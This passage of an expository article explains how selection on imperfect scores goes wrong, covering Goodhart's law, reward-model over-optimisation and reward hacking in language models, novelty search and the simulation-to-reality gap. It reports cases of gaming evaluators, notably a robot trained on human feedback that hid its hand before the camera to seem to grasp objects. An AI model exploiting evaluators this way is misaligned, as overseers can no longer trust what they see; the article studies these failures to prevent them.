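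Repeated tests can recover some of that loss. If the error's variance is *v*, the selected robot's expected goal value is the average maximum of one standard normal draw per robot, divided by √(1 + *v*). Averaging four independent tests reduces *v* from 1 to 1/4. With 1,000 tests available, testing 1,000 robots once gives an expected goal value of 2.29, while testing 250 robots four times each gives about 2.52. Too much repetition leaves too few robots to compare. With 100 tests each, the engineer can compare only ten robots, and the expected goal value drops to 1.53.

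Noise also does limited damage over many generations. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple random search can succeed even if a constant fraction of fitness evaluations are wrong, provided the program doesn't retest parents in every generation. If a faulty evaluation lets a weak candidate in, it takes only a short search to find a candidate that truly deserves the score. Retesting does more harm because it can make a good parent look bad, so that an inferior offspring replaces it.

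An engineer who inspects only the finalists may wrongly conclude that the score has stopped working. In the normal example, the correlation between score and goal value is 0.71 across all robots but only about 0.25 among the top-scoring thousandth, because their scores are so similar. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that for normal variables the correlation among top scorers tends to zero as selection becomes stronger, while the goal value keeps rising if it varies more than the error does. The paper calls this the benign case, and it holds even if the error and the goal are correlated.

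### Heavy-tailed errors and loopholes

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential, so huge values occasionally occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal value, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal value's, the expected goal value of these candidates approaches the population average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent candidate. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the goal value has no upper limit, the expected goal value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

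Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, cover the case between these two. When the error's tail falls exponentially and the goal value has a maximum, the goal value levels off above its average but below that maximum as selection gets stronger. They also found that the harm can come late. In their simulations with the mildest heavy-tailed error, the goal value was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall back.

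A hypothetical simulator fault shows how rare errors can undo selection. The fault affects one robot in 1,000 and adds a bonus larger than any ordinary score. The bonuses vary so widely that the affected robot with the largest bonus ranks highest. In one version, the fault is equally likely to affect good and bad robots. In the other, it affects only robots that have stopped attempting the job, all of which have a goal value of −2. The table gives the winner's expected goal value, where an average robot has a value of about 0.

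| Robots tested | Normal error only | Fault strikes at random | Fault needs a useless robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

With ten robots, the engineer would hardly notice the fault, because 99 samples in 100 don't contain an affected robot. With 10,000, an affected robot is almost certain to win. If the fault is equally likely in any robot, the engineer has run 10,000 tests to get an average one. If it occurs only in useless robots, picking a robot at random would have been better. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls it weak Goodhart when selection achieves nothing and strong Goodhart when it does harm.

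Loopholes usually resemble the last column, where large errors accompany low goal values. A three-metre tower scores well because it is tall and rigid, but the same features prevent it from walking. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a mathematical example of this kind, in which selection drives the goal value towards its minimum. Doubling the score threshold divides the expected goal value by four with one setting of the error's tail and by eight with a thinner tail, so a thin tail doesn't help when errors and poor quality go together.

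Even normally distributed errors in the score can be harmful if they vary most among bad candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring of *n* candidates can then be worse than a random pick, because the candidates with the widest errors are the most likely to reach an extreme score. In one simulation where selection failed in this way, the score still had a rank accuracy (a measure of how well it orders candidates) of 0.83.

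Loopholes are also worse than noise because they are heritable. If the engineer retests the best of 1,000 robots from the normal example, its expected score drops from 4.58 to 2.29 because the luck doesn't repeat. A robot that exploits a loophole gets its high score again, and so do its offspring, so the loophole looks like a reliable skill.

### More search towards a mistaken target

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao analyse selection on a measure that has no noise but favours the wrong behaviour. Each agent in their model chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation, *a* succeeds for all agents with probability *p*; otherwise *b* succeeds for all of them. Only agents that chose the successful action leave offspring.

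The agents in a lineage all choose *a* with the same probability, *f*. If *f* were 1, the whole lineage would die out the first time *b* succeeded, so it pays to spread the risk. Long-run growth is fastest when *f* = *p*. Lo and Zhao define growth regret as the growth that a lineage loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, by behaving differently:

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

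Now the environment changes, and the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly all agents still behave at 0.4, which gives them a regret of 0.081, a loss of about 8 per cent in growth per generation. A small second lineage already behaves at 0.6.

Each generation, the lineage that lags behind creates *n* variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random share of the gap to a target. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a further fixed share of the gap. This works well when the target is correct. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, selection alone took 145 generations to cut regret to 1 per cent of its initial value, while search took 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

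Theorem 5 concerns an evaluator with a mistaken target, such as 0.8 instead of 0.6. It has three parts:

1. Measured against the evaluator's target, regret shrinks at the same long-run rate as it would with a correct target, and more variants make it shrink faster.
2. The lineage's true regret approaches the regret of behaving at the mistaken target. For 0.8 this is 0.105, which is worse than the 0.081 it had before it adapted.
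3. The population's true regret nevertheless falls to zero in the end, because the lineage that behaves at 0.6 outgrows the other.

The lineage passes through the right answer on its way from 0.4 to 0.8. With the settings from Lo and Zhao's simulations and one variant per generation, its average behaviour would be 0.53 after one generation, 0.62 after two and 0.79 after ten. With ten variants per generation, it would be 0.60 after one generation and 0.70 after two. Using more variants therefore gets the lineage to the right answer sooner, but also gives the engineer less time to stop there. The engineer can't tell from the evaluator's scores that the lineage has passed the right answer, because the scores improve with every generation.

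Adapting to a mistaken target still leaves less regret than the original behaviour if the target is between 0.4 and about 0.78. Adapting to a target of 0.65 removes more than nine-tenths of the loss, leaving a regret of only 0.005.

But a small mistake takes much longer to correct. Selection on real outcomes favours the better lineage only in proportion to its growth advantage, which equals the other lineage's regret. If the better lineage starts as one agent in 10,000, it needs roughly ln(10,000)/0.105 generations, or about 88, to make up half the population when the target is 0.8, and about 1,700 when the target is 0.65. The time grows so much because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the optimum, and that distance is a quarter as large at 0.65. The slower correction doesn't reduce the eventual loss. In both cases the population eventually consists almost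 entirely of descendants of one agent in 10,000, so it ends up about 10,000 times smaller than if every agent had behaved at 0.6 from the start.

The correction depends on assumptions that a designer can't count on. The better lineage must exist from the start, because the model has no mutation that could create it, and it must keep its behaviour and stay free of the evaluator's influence. Most importantly, real outcomes determine which individuals reproduce in the model, and the evaluator only steers the behaviour of one lineage. An engineer who breeds robots from their scores lets the evaluator control reproduction too, so a robot that behaves well but is scored badly has no advantage. The correction also serves only reproductive success, so it wouldn't help a designer with a different goal.

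The harm from extra search is better supported than the recovery, because it requires only that the evaluator's target stays fixed and that search makes progress towards it. Real search is less orderly than in the model, though, where every variant moves in the intended direction.

### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

The best measurements of this problem come from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores to choose better answers or train the language model to produce them. Choosing the highest-scoring of *n* answers is one generation of artificial selection without inheritance.

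Measuring the true quality of so many answers would require a lot of human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold score rose at first, then stalled or fell. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the proxy on fresh human feedback slows this process, but each round helps less than the one before.

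Performance on the real goal does not always rise and then fall as selection on a proxy gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy does no harm if it is wrong by the same amount for every candidate, since it still ranks them correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, performance on the real goal either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as selection strengthens.

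Heavy-tailed error does not seem to be the usual reason that stronger selection misses the goal. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 answers from a language model and scored them with a reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and without independence, stronger selection can miss the goal even when errors are light-tailed.

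### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy can correlate highly with the goal and still be unsafe. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | How often it occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

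The correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88, yet the answer with the highest score is the worst one. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raises the expected quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because the sample usually contains a good answer and rarely contains the trick. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.47.

Gui and colleagues turn this into a test. Rank a large sample of candidates by score, and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality at rank *u*, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. The expected quality of the best of *n* is then

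*V*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*

As *n* grows, the formula puts more weight on the highest ranks. With 64 candidates, half of all winners come from roughly the top 1 per cent. If true quality never falls as rank rises, stronger selection never does harm, however large the errors are. If quality falls near the top, selection that seldom reaches those ranks is still safe. A proxy is therefore good enough for choosing the best of *n* if quality does not fall through roughly the top 1/*n* of the scores.

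By this test, most of the reward models that Gui and colleagues examined were good enough for moderate selection. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model worked best with two candidates, and with 32 the share of correct programs was 6 percentage points lower. With three others, choosing by score lowered the share from the start, and for two of these the loss reached about 17 points.

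Gui and colleagues used half of the data to set a limit on *n* and the other half to check it. The limit raised correctness by 9 points in the six bad combinations. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as the new test did, but the spread of the scores alone did not, so a designer needs to check true outcomes for at least some candidates.

The amount of data behind a proxy also limits how much selection it can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold model. For each one they found the *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the best true result. The gain was roughly proportional to

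√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far selection moves the answers from their original distribution. For the best of *n*, *K* is about ln *n* − 1 when *n* is large. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, further selection has no more information to work with and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify roughly ten times as many candidates. The reward is modest, however, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent. The data fit the formula closely, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm of *M* fits almost as well.

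*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that act in the world. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy does worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can benefit from a proxy that carries very little information about the goal.

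In the warehouse example, the engineer can rank a sample of robots by score and test the top ones on real deliveries. An engineer who keeps 1 robot in 100 should test the top 1 per cent, not a random selection. However, Gui and colleagues' test applies to a fixed set of candidates, and evolution replaces the candidates in every generation. Keeping the best fifth ten times in a row is very roughly equivalent to choosing 1 robot in about 10 million, and mutation adds bodies that the first generation could not have contained. A score that passed the test among early robots can fail among their descendants, so the engineer has to repeat the test as the population changes.

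## Selecting for novelty, minimum standards or human preference

The scores in the previous section could rank a bad robot first. Even a score that ranks the best possible robot first can stop evolution from producing it, because selection acts on early, unskilled robots, whose scores may be a poor guide to what their descendants could do. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by rewarding new behaviour, letting every agent above a pass mark reproduce, keeping the best agent of each type, and letting people choose.

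### A dead end close to the exit

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from the exit of a maze and is scored on how many metres closer to the exit it is when time runs out. One corridor leads straight towards the exit but ends at a wall 2 metres short of it. The only open route first leads away, to a point 14 metres from the exit, before it turns back.

The score measures the goal correctly, since only a robot at the exit gets all 10 points. But a robot that drives into the dead end gets 8 points, one that never moves gets 0, and one that reaches the far point of the open route gets −4. Selection therefore fills the population with robots that drive into the dead end and removes those that had begun to find the way out, and stronger selection removes them sooner.

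Researchers call a problem deceptive when steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, which releases your fingers only if you first push them further in. Scoring the remaining distance along the open route would remove the deception from this maze, but the designer would already have to know the route.

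### Rewarding robots for ending up somewhere new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search drops the distance score. The program records each robot's behaviour, which in the maze is simply the place where it stopped. It then compares that place with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The robot's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

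ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *k*

Here μᵢ is the *i*th nearest neighbour, and dist is the squared distance between the two stopping places. The most novel robots reproduce, and any robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold joins the archive. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end scores almost nothing, while the first to reach the far point of the open route scores well. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can end the search.

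Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots with six distance sensors and four sensors for the direction of the exit. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and changed only the selection criterion. Each run in the first two mazes allowed up to 250,000 tests. The hard maze requires a longer detour away from the exit than the medium one.

| Criterion | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze with two walls removed |
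| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40, after 56,334 tests on average | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40, after 18,274 tests on average | 39 of 40, after 35,109 tests on average | 5 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tried |

In the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search failed when two outer walls were removed (last column), because a robot could always stop somewhere new in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze.

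Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged walkers, which had 15 simulated seconds to get as far as they could. Selection for distance produced walkers that covered 2.88 metres on average over 50 runs and 6.8 metres at best. Novelty search, which compared the path of each robot's centre of mass second by second, averaged 4.04 metres and reached 13.7. Their explanation, which also applies to the three-metre column, is that a distance score can reward whichever robot falls furthest, whereas under novelty search a robot has to stay up to do anything new once evolution has tried the limited number of ways to fall.

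### Letting everyone above a pass mark reproduce

To keep robots from wandering off, Lehman and Stanley added a minimal criterion, a condition that an agent must meet before its novelty counts, such as staying inside the maze. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, report that novelty search with this criterion solved two maze tasks more consistently than either novelty or fitness alone.

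A pass mark can also be the only criterion, so that all agents above it have the same number of offspring. This limits the damage from a faulty score. Among the four warehouse robots, the falling column made up 81 per cent of the population after three rounds of selection on distance. With a pass mark of 0.3 metres, which only the shuffling robot misses, and equal shares for the robots that pass, the column would make up a third of the population after one round and stay there. However, the robot that limps would have as many offspring as the one that walks steadily.

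Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the minimum standard for reproducing. In their world, Chromaria, coloured creatures must find ground similar in colour to their own bodies and plant themselves there. Each creature that succeeds becomes part of the ground and joins a queue of parents. Soros and colleagues ran the world 50 times, for up to 350,000 reproductions a run, and counted how many of 216 possible colour mixes appeared.

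| Required colour match | Colour mixes that appeared, on average | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 178.5 | Bodies and behaviour kept changing |
| 75% | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None, every creature reproduces | 216 | Creatures stopped trying to plant, and the world froze |

In the last row's group, every colour appeared but many creatures just ran into walls, so a count of colours alone would have been a misleading measure of success. In the other three groups, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled during a run, although nothing rewarded them for planting better than the standard required. Even a fixed standard favours reliability, because a lineage whose offspring often fail leaves fewer descendants.

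Gomes and colleagues point out that choosing the pass mark takes knowledge of the task. If no early agent meets it, the bootstrap problem returns. If it is very strict, most mutants fail and their tests are wasted. Gomes and colleagues' own version starts with a low fitness requirement and raises it as the population improves.

The pass mark can also depend on other evolving things. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes and robots together. A maze could reproduce if some robot solved it, and a robot could reproduce if it solved some maze. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. The rule also stops impossible mazes from reproducing, whereas COvolve needed hand-written checks to exclude them.

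### Keeping the best agent of each type

Novelty search has no reason to improve a robot once it has found one that works. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, combines variety with performance. The designer chooses a score and a few features, such as height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into steps, which gives a grid of cells. After placing some random agents in the grid, the program repeats four steps:

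1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its agent.
2. Test the copy, recording its score and its features.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
4. Put the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy scores higher than the occupant.

A tall robot therefore competes only with robots of about the same height and weight. Mouret and Clune tried this on soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes, which could be stiff "bone", soft tissue or one of two kinds of muscle. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. In earlier work with ordinary selection, Clune and colleagues had tried many settings to get robots with bone, but these rarely evolved. Mouret and Clune made the share of bone one feature and the share of the space filled the other, with 16,384 cells for the combinations. The resulting designs ranged smoothly from fast and flexible, like a rabbit, to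 slow and heavy-shelled, like a turtle.

Given the same number of tests, MAP-Elites filled far more cells than two ordinary evolutionary algorithms, one of which also rewarded diversity. Its fastest robot was not significantly faster than theirs, and the robots in its filled cells fell further short, on average, of the best known robot of their type, probably because it had spread its tests over so many types. These data come from only 20 completed runs, and Mouret and Clune call them preliminary.

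The grid also exposed a loophole. Every map had a narrow strip of surprisingly fast robots where about 7 per cent of the space was filled. They were upright sheets one cube thick, and some quirk of the simulator helped them move. Mouret and Clune think it might have taken hundreds or thousands of runs to notice this with ordinary selection. The grid also confined the sheets to their own cells. In the warehouse, a grid sorted by height would likewise let the falling column take the three-metre cell while the short walker kept its own. But this works only if the loophole depends on a feature the grid sorts by. If a simulator fault helped robots of any height, robots that exploited it would fill the whole map.

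A varied collection is useful in itself when conditions change. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes a six-legged robot that stores such a collection of ways to walk. After losing a leg, it tries promising ones until one works well, which takes less than two minutes.

### Letting people choose

In interactive evolution, people choose which individuals reproduce. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where visitors breed pictures this way. A visitor sees 15 images, selects between 1 and 14 of them, and gets a new screen of mutated offspring. Small networks of mathematical functions generate the images and can grow more complex over generations.

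People normally tire of this after 10 to 20 generations, which is rarely enough to produce a good picture. Picbreeder therefore lets visitors publish an image and lets anyone else continue from it. One user evolved a landscape from scratch in 40 generations, and another turned an existing landscape into a different one in 14. By 2011 users had published over 7,000 images, the product of more than 140,000 generations. The Living Image Project instead pooled everyone's votes to choose each generation's parents, and completed 25 generations in 14 months. Letting each person follow their own taste was faster and avoided compromises that nobody liked.

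Even so, people evaluate slowly. Novelty search needed about 35,000 tests to solve the hard maze. If people did that testing with 15 robots on each screen, it would take roughly 2,300 screens, or about 117 people working for 20 generations each. People might need fewer tests, because they can notice a promising robot that no formula would pick out. An engineer watching the warehouse robots would reject the falling column at once.

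But human choice is also a proxy, except where the goal is to please the viewer, as in Picbreeder. Looks are enough for a picture of a car, but a robot has to actually carry the box, and the person choosing sees it from only one angle for a few seconds. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI reported that one robot, meant to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp them. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, much as one would close a loophole in a formula. The people in that experiment were rewarding what looked right, and selection by people can produce behavior that only looks right as readily as learning did.

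### The case against fixed objectives

Lehman and Stanley generalize from results like these. Reaching an ambitious goal takes intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones, and these usually don't resemble the goal. Nobody knows beforehand what they are, or the problem would already be easy. Scoring candidates by closeness to the goal therefore discards stepping stones, and it is likely to discard more of them the more ambitious the goal is. Measuring closeness more accurately doesn't help, because the stepping stones really are far from the goal. Lehman and Stanley suggest giving up the goal as the criterion and instead collecting whatever is new or interesting to see where it leads.

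*NOVELEAT*, a student paper on novelty search, describes how Brian Woolley and Stanley took images that Picbreeder users had evolved and tried to evolve them again, this time scoring each candidate by how closely it matched the target. They couldn't reach the same quality, even though users had already shown that the images could be evolved. One target was a skull whose ancestors in Picbreeder did not look like skulls, and people had kept them for other reasons. Stanley argues that a better image-matcher would have done worse, since it would have rejected those ancestors more reliably.

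The maps that MAP-Elites produced support the same conclusion. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of their best networks on a pattern-recognition task, the lineages passed through distant parts of the grid. Lehman and Stanley (2011) add in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art have all advanced without a single shared goal.

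The Picbreeder test shows that matching a distant target is a poor way to reach it, but not that exploration reaches chosen targets reliably. Picbreeder's users found a skull without being asked to. If the space contains millions of attractive images, free exploration will find some of them, but its chance of finding any particular one may be tiny. Nobody knows whether a new group of users would find the skull again. This matters much more to an engineer who needs a box carried than to someone who wants interesting pictures.

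### Someone still has to choose

Dropping the objective also leaves the designer with choices that guide the search much as an objective would. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that a novelty measure, like a fitness function, must suit the task. They compared robots by where they stopped, and the goal was a place, so the measure already contained a strong hint about what mattered. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, which treats robots in quite different places as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. But it tolerated many changes that kept distant places distinct. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one made no significant difference, and a coarse grid of places usually worked too.

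Gomes and colleagues think this choice still demands less of the designer than devising a score for each intermediate step. The designer has to know which aspects of behaviour matter, but not in what order they must evolve or how each affects success. This reduces the designer's work, though it is hard to say by how much outside the usual test problems. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses mazes and compares robots by their final positions.

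Another reply is that the objective's only fault was being too coarse. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the score in a maze into parts, one for the reward earned in each region. It then uses lexicase selection, which goes through the parts in random order and keeps only the best remaining candidates at each one. A robot that does well in one neglected region can become a parent even if its total is poor. With 16 or 64 parts, this beat MAP-Elites without any explicit reward for diversity. But dividing the maze into regions reintroduces much the same information as recording where robots stop, so the result supports both sides. The search needed a reason to keep robots that were good in different places, and objectives could provide it.

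Someone must also recognise a useful result. In the maze, novelty search stopped when a robot came within five units of the exit, so the goal was still the final test, although it was no longer used to select parents. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the most promising results of novelty search with an ordinary fitness function, and they deny that novelty search is simply "better". The warehouse engineer could build a MAP-Elites grid of robots that hold a box in different ways, then choose among them by deliveries. This would help most if selection on deliveries alone had stalled.

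### An AI model as the judge of novelty

Some researchers now use AI models as judges, because people tire and hand-written novelty measures are crude. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which Stanley co-wrote, used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and pictures that people would describe similarly tend to get similar lists. To find simulated worlds that keep producing something new, the program compares each picture of a world with all earlier pictures of that world and favours worlds whose new pictures keep differing from the earlier ones.

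Kumar and colleagues applied this to all 262,144 rule sets of a family of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Conway's Game of Life, which people have admired for decades for its rich patterns, ranked in the top 5 per cent. A related search for variety in other simulations found flocking patterns and creature-like shapes that nobody had seen before. The collections looked more varied to people when worlds were compared by CLIP's numbers rather than pixel by pixel.

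The agreement with human taste is loose, since the top 5 per cent still contains about 13,000 rule sets. CLIP was also trained on pictures and captions made by people, so its measure of difference depends on what those people depicted and described. It suits a search for worlds that look interesting, but it would also score a robot as novel for hiding its hand behind a box in a new way.

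## Testing evolved agents outside the environment that selected them

Whatever criterion the engineer used, the winning robot has carried boxes only in a simulated warehouse, where its motors never overheated and its feet never slipped on a dusty floor. Before anyone relies on it, the engineer needs to know how well it will perform outside the simulation. The engineer also has to keep the results of that test out of the selection process, because robots could otherwise evolve to exploit the test.

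### Why robots evolved in simulation fail on hardware

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, attributes the reality gap to the fact that every simulation models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately. Selection makes both problems worse by favouring robots that benefit from the errors. Jakobi counts a robot as having crossed the gap if it does its job in the real world, even if it doesn't move exactly as it did in simulation.

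Whether adding noise to the simulated sensors and motors helps controllers work on a real robot depends on the kind of noise. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this with a simulation based on careful measurements of the Khepera, the small two-wheeled robot from the corridor experiment. When they added more noise than the real robot has, controllers evolved that made use of it. These controllers did well in simulation but, as Jakobi recalls, "failed miserably" on the robot. Because the extra noise was present in every trial, controllers could depend on it as they could on any other constant feature of the simulation.

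### Making unreliable features too variable to exploit

Jakobi's answer was the minimal simulation. It rests on the observation that a simulation has to be right only about the features a robot actually uses. The designer follows three rules:

1. Choose a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is enough for the task, and model only those.
2. Vary everything else in the simulation at random from trial to trial, so widely that the only workable strategy is to ignore it.
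3. Vary the chosen interactions slightly from trial to trial too, so that the robot has to tolerate errors in the model.

An invented example shows why the variation has to come between trials. Suppose one robot scores 100 when a simulator fault is present and 20 when it isn't, while another doesn't use the fault and always scores 80. The first robot wins if every trial has the fault, but averages 60 and loses if only half do. It loses whenever more than a quarter of the trials are free of the fault.

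Jakobi first tried the method on a task that requires memory. A Khepera robot drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light shining from one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation, about 300 lines of code, replaced the maze with two separate corridors. The program simulated the robot in the first corridor, then turned it 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of the second. This simplification was possible because the robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in the maze they return the same readings as in a plain corridor.

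Jakobi's simulated maze had a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening. He made the readings from that stretch of wall useless by setting them high in some trials, low in others, and random in others. He also varied the width and length of the corridors and the robot's starting angle between trials.

A typical run took about 1,000 generations and four hours of computing. On a real robot the same trials would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then put one evolved network on a Khepera robot and ran it 60 times in a real maze. It turned the correct way every time, including 20 trials in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Sixty successes in a row could still occur with a true failure rate of almost 5 per cent.

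The second task was harder to simulate because it involved vision. A camera robot hung from a gantry had to drive to a white triangle and ignore a white square while overhead lamps flashed on and off at different rates. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved on the real gantry were about 80 per cent reliable in suitable light, but failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulation specified only ranges for the camera's readings. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, a point on a black wall could return 0 to 13, a point on a white shape 14 or 15, and a point on the floor or ceiling any value. The way readings varied within those ranges changed from trial to trial. One evolved network reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials under the flashing lamps.

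That is much better than 80 per cent, but it isn't a clean comparison of simulation with hardware, because Jakobi also changed the type of network and the evolutionary algorithm. With the earlier network and algorithm, repeated runs in the minimal simulation failed to produce a reliable controller. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, later counted more than 50 successful controllers for the same task, each of which reached the triangle in at least 30 real trials in a row. They defined success as passing those trials, so we can't tell from the count how many evolved controllers fell short. They write that controllers from minimal simulations work perfectly on the real robot, and the method later produced a walking controller for a robot with sixteen motors.

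The designer still has to find every feature of the simulation that has no basis in reality, and Jakobi admits that some are hard to spot. If the designer varies too much, nothing evolves. The robot also can't use any real feature that the designer left out. In the warehouse, the engineer would probably model how the feet grip the floor, within a measured range, and randomise what happens when a box gets wedged against a shelf. Robots would then evolve to keep boxes away from shelves, even if a real shelf would be a useful support.

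### Selecting for behaviour that carries over

The transferability approach includes occasional tests on the real robot while evolution is running, which minimal simulation does not. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe the transferability approach as giving the algorithm information about the limits of the simulation. The robots with the highest simulated scores often exploit badly modelled physics, so performance and transfer can conflict and should be separate objectives.

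The program occasionally runs a candidate on the physical robot and measures how far its real behaviour departs from its simulated behaviour. From these few measurements, it learns a transferability function, which uses a description of any candidate to predict how well the simulation matches reality for it. The program can then estimate transferability for thousands of candidates without running them on the robot. It uses multi-objective selection, with simulated score and estimated transferability as the objectives.

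*The Transferability Approach* (2013), a longer paper by the same three researchers, tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot with eight joints that had to walk. In both cases, it took only about ten experiments on the physical robot to find controllers that performed and transferred well.

Transferability alone would be a bad criterion, since a robot that stands still behaves the same way in simulation and in reality. The predicted transferability is also a proxy based on only about ten trials, so the final winner still needs to be tested on the hardware.

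Developers can also use real trials to correct the simulator. Most developers of walking robots now train one controller by trial and error in simulation instead of breeding a population, but they face the same gap between simulation and reality. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA trained controllers to copy human movements and ran them on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They recorded how its movements differed from the simulated ones, then trained a second network to adjust the simulated motor commands so that the simulation reproduced the recordings. Further training in the corrected simulator brought the robot's movements closer to the targets than randomising the simulator's physics or re-measuring its physical parameters did. For the real robot, the correction covered only the ankles, partly because demanding movements overheated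 the motors and damaged two robots during data collection.

### Evolving on one chip in one room

If the simulator is the problem, a designer can test every candidate on the physical device instead. Evolution on a real robot is slow and wears out the machine, but an electronic circuit can be tested every few seconds.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip with cells that software can rewire. The task, which many people thought was impossible, was to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one using a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. The circuit had no clock to time the signal against, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to measure.

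Each of the 50 circuits in a generation received ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order. Its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Thompson calibrated the formula so that a circuit that merely copied its input scored zero, because otherwise evolution got stuck on such circuits. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output switched between 0 and 5 volts with no visible error. The run took two to three weeks.

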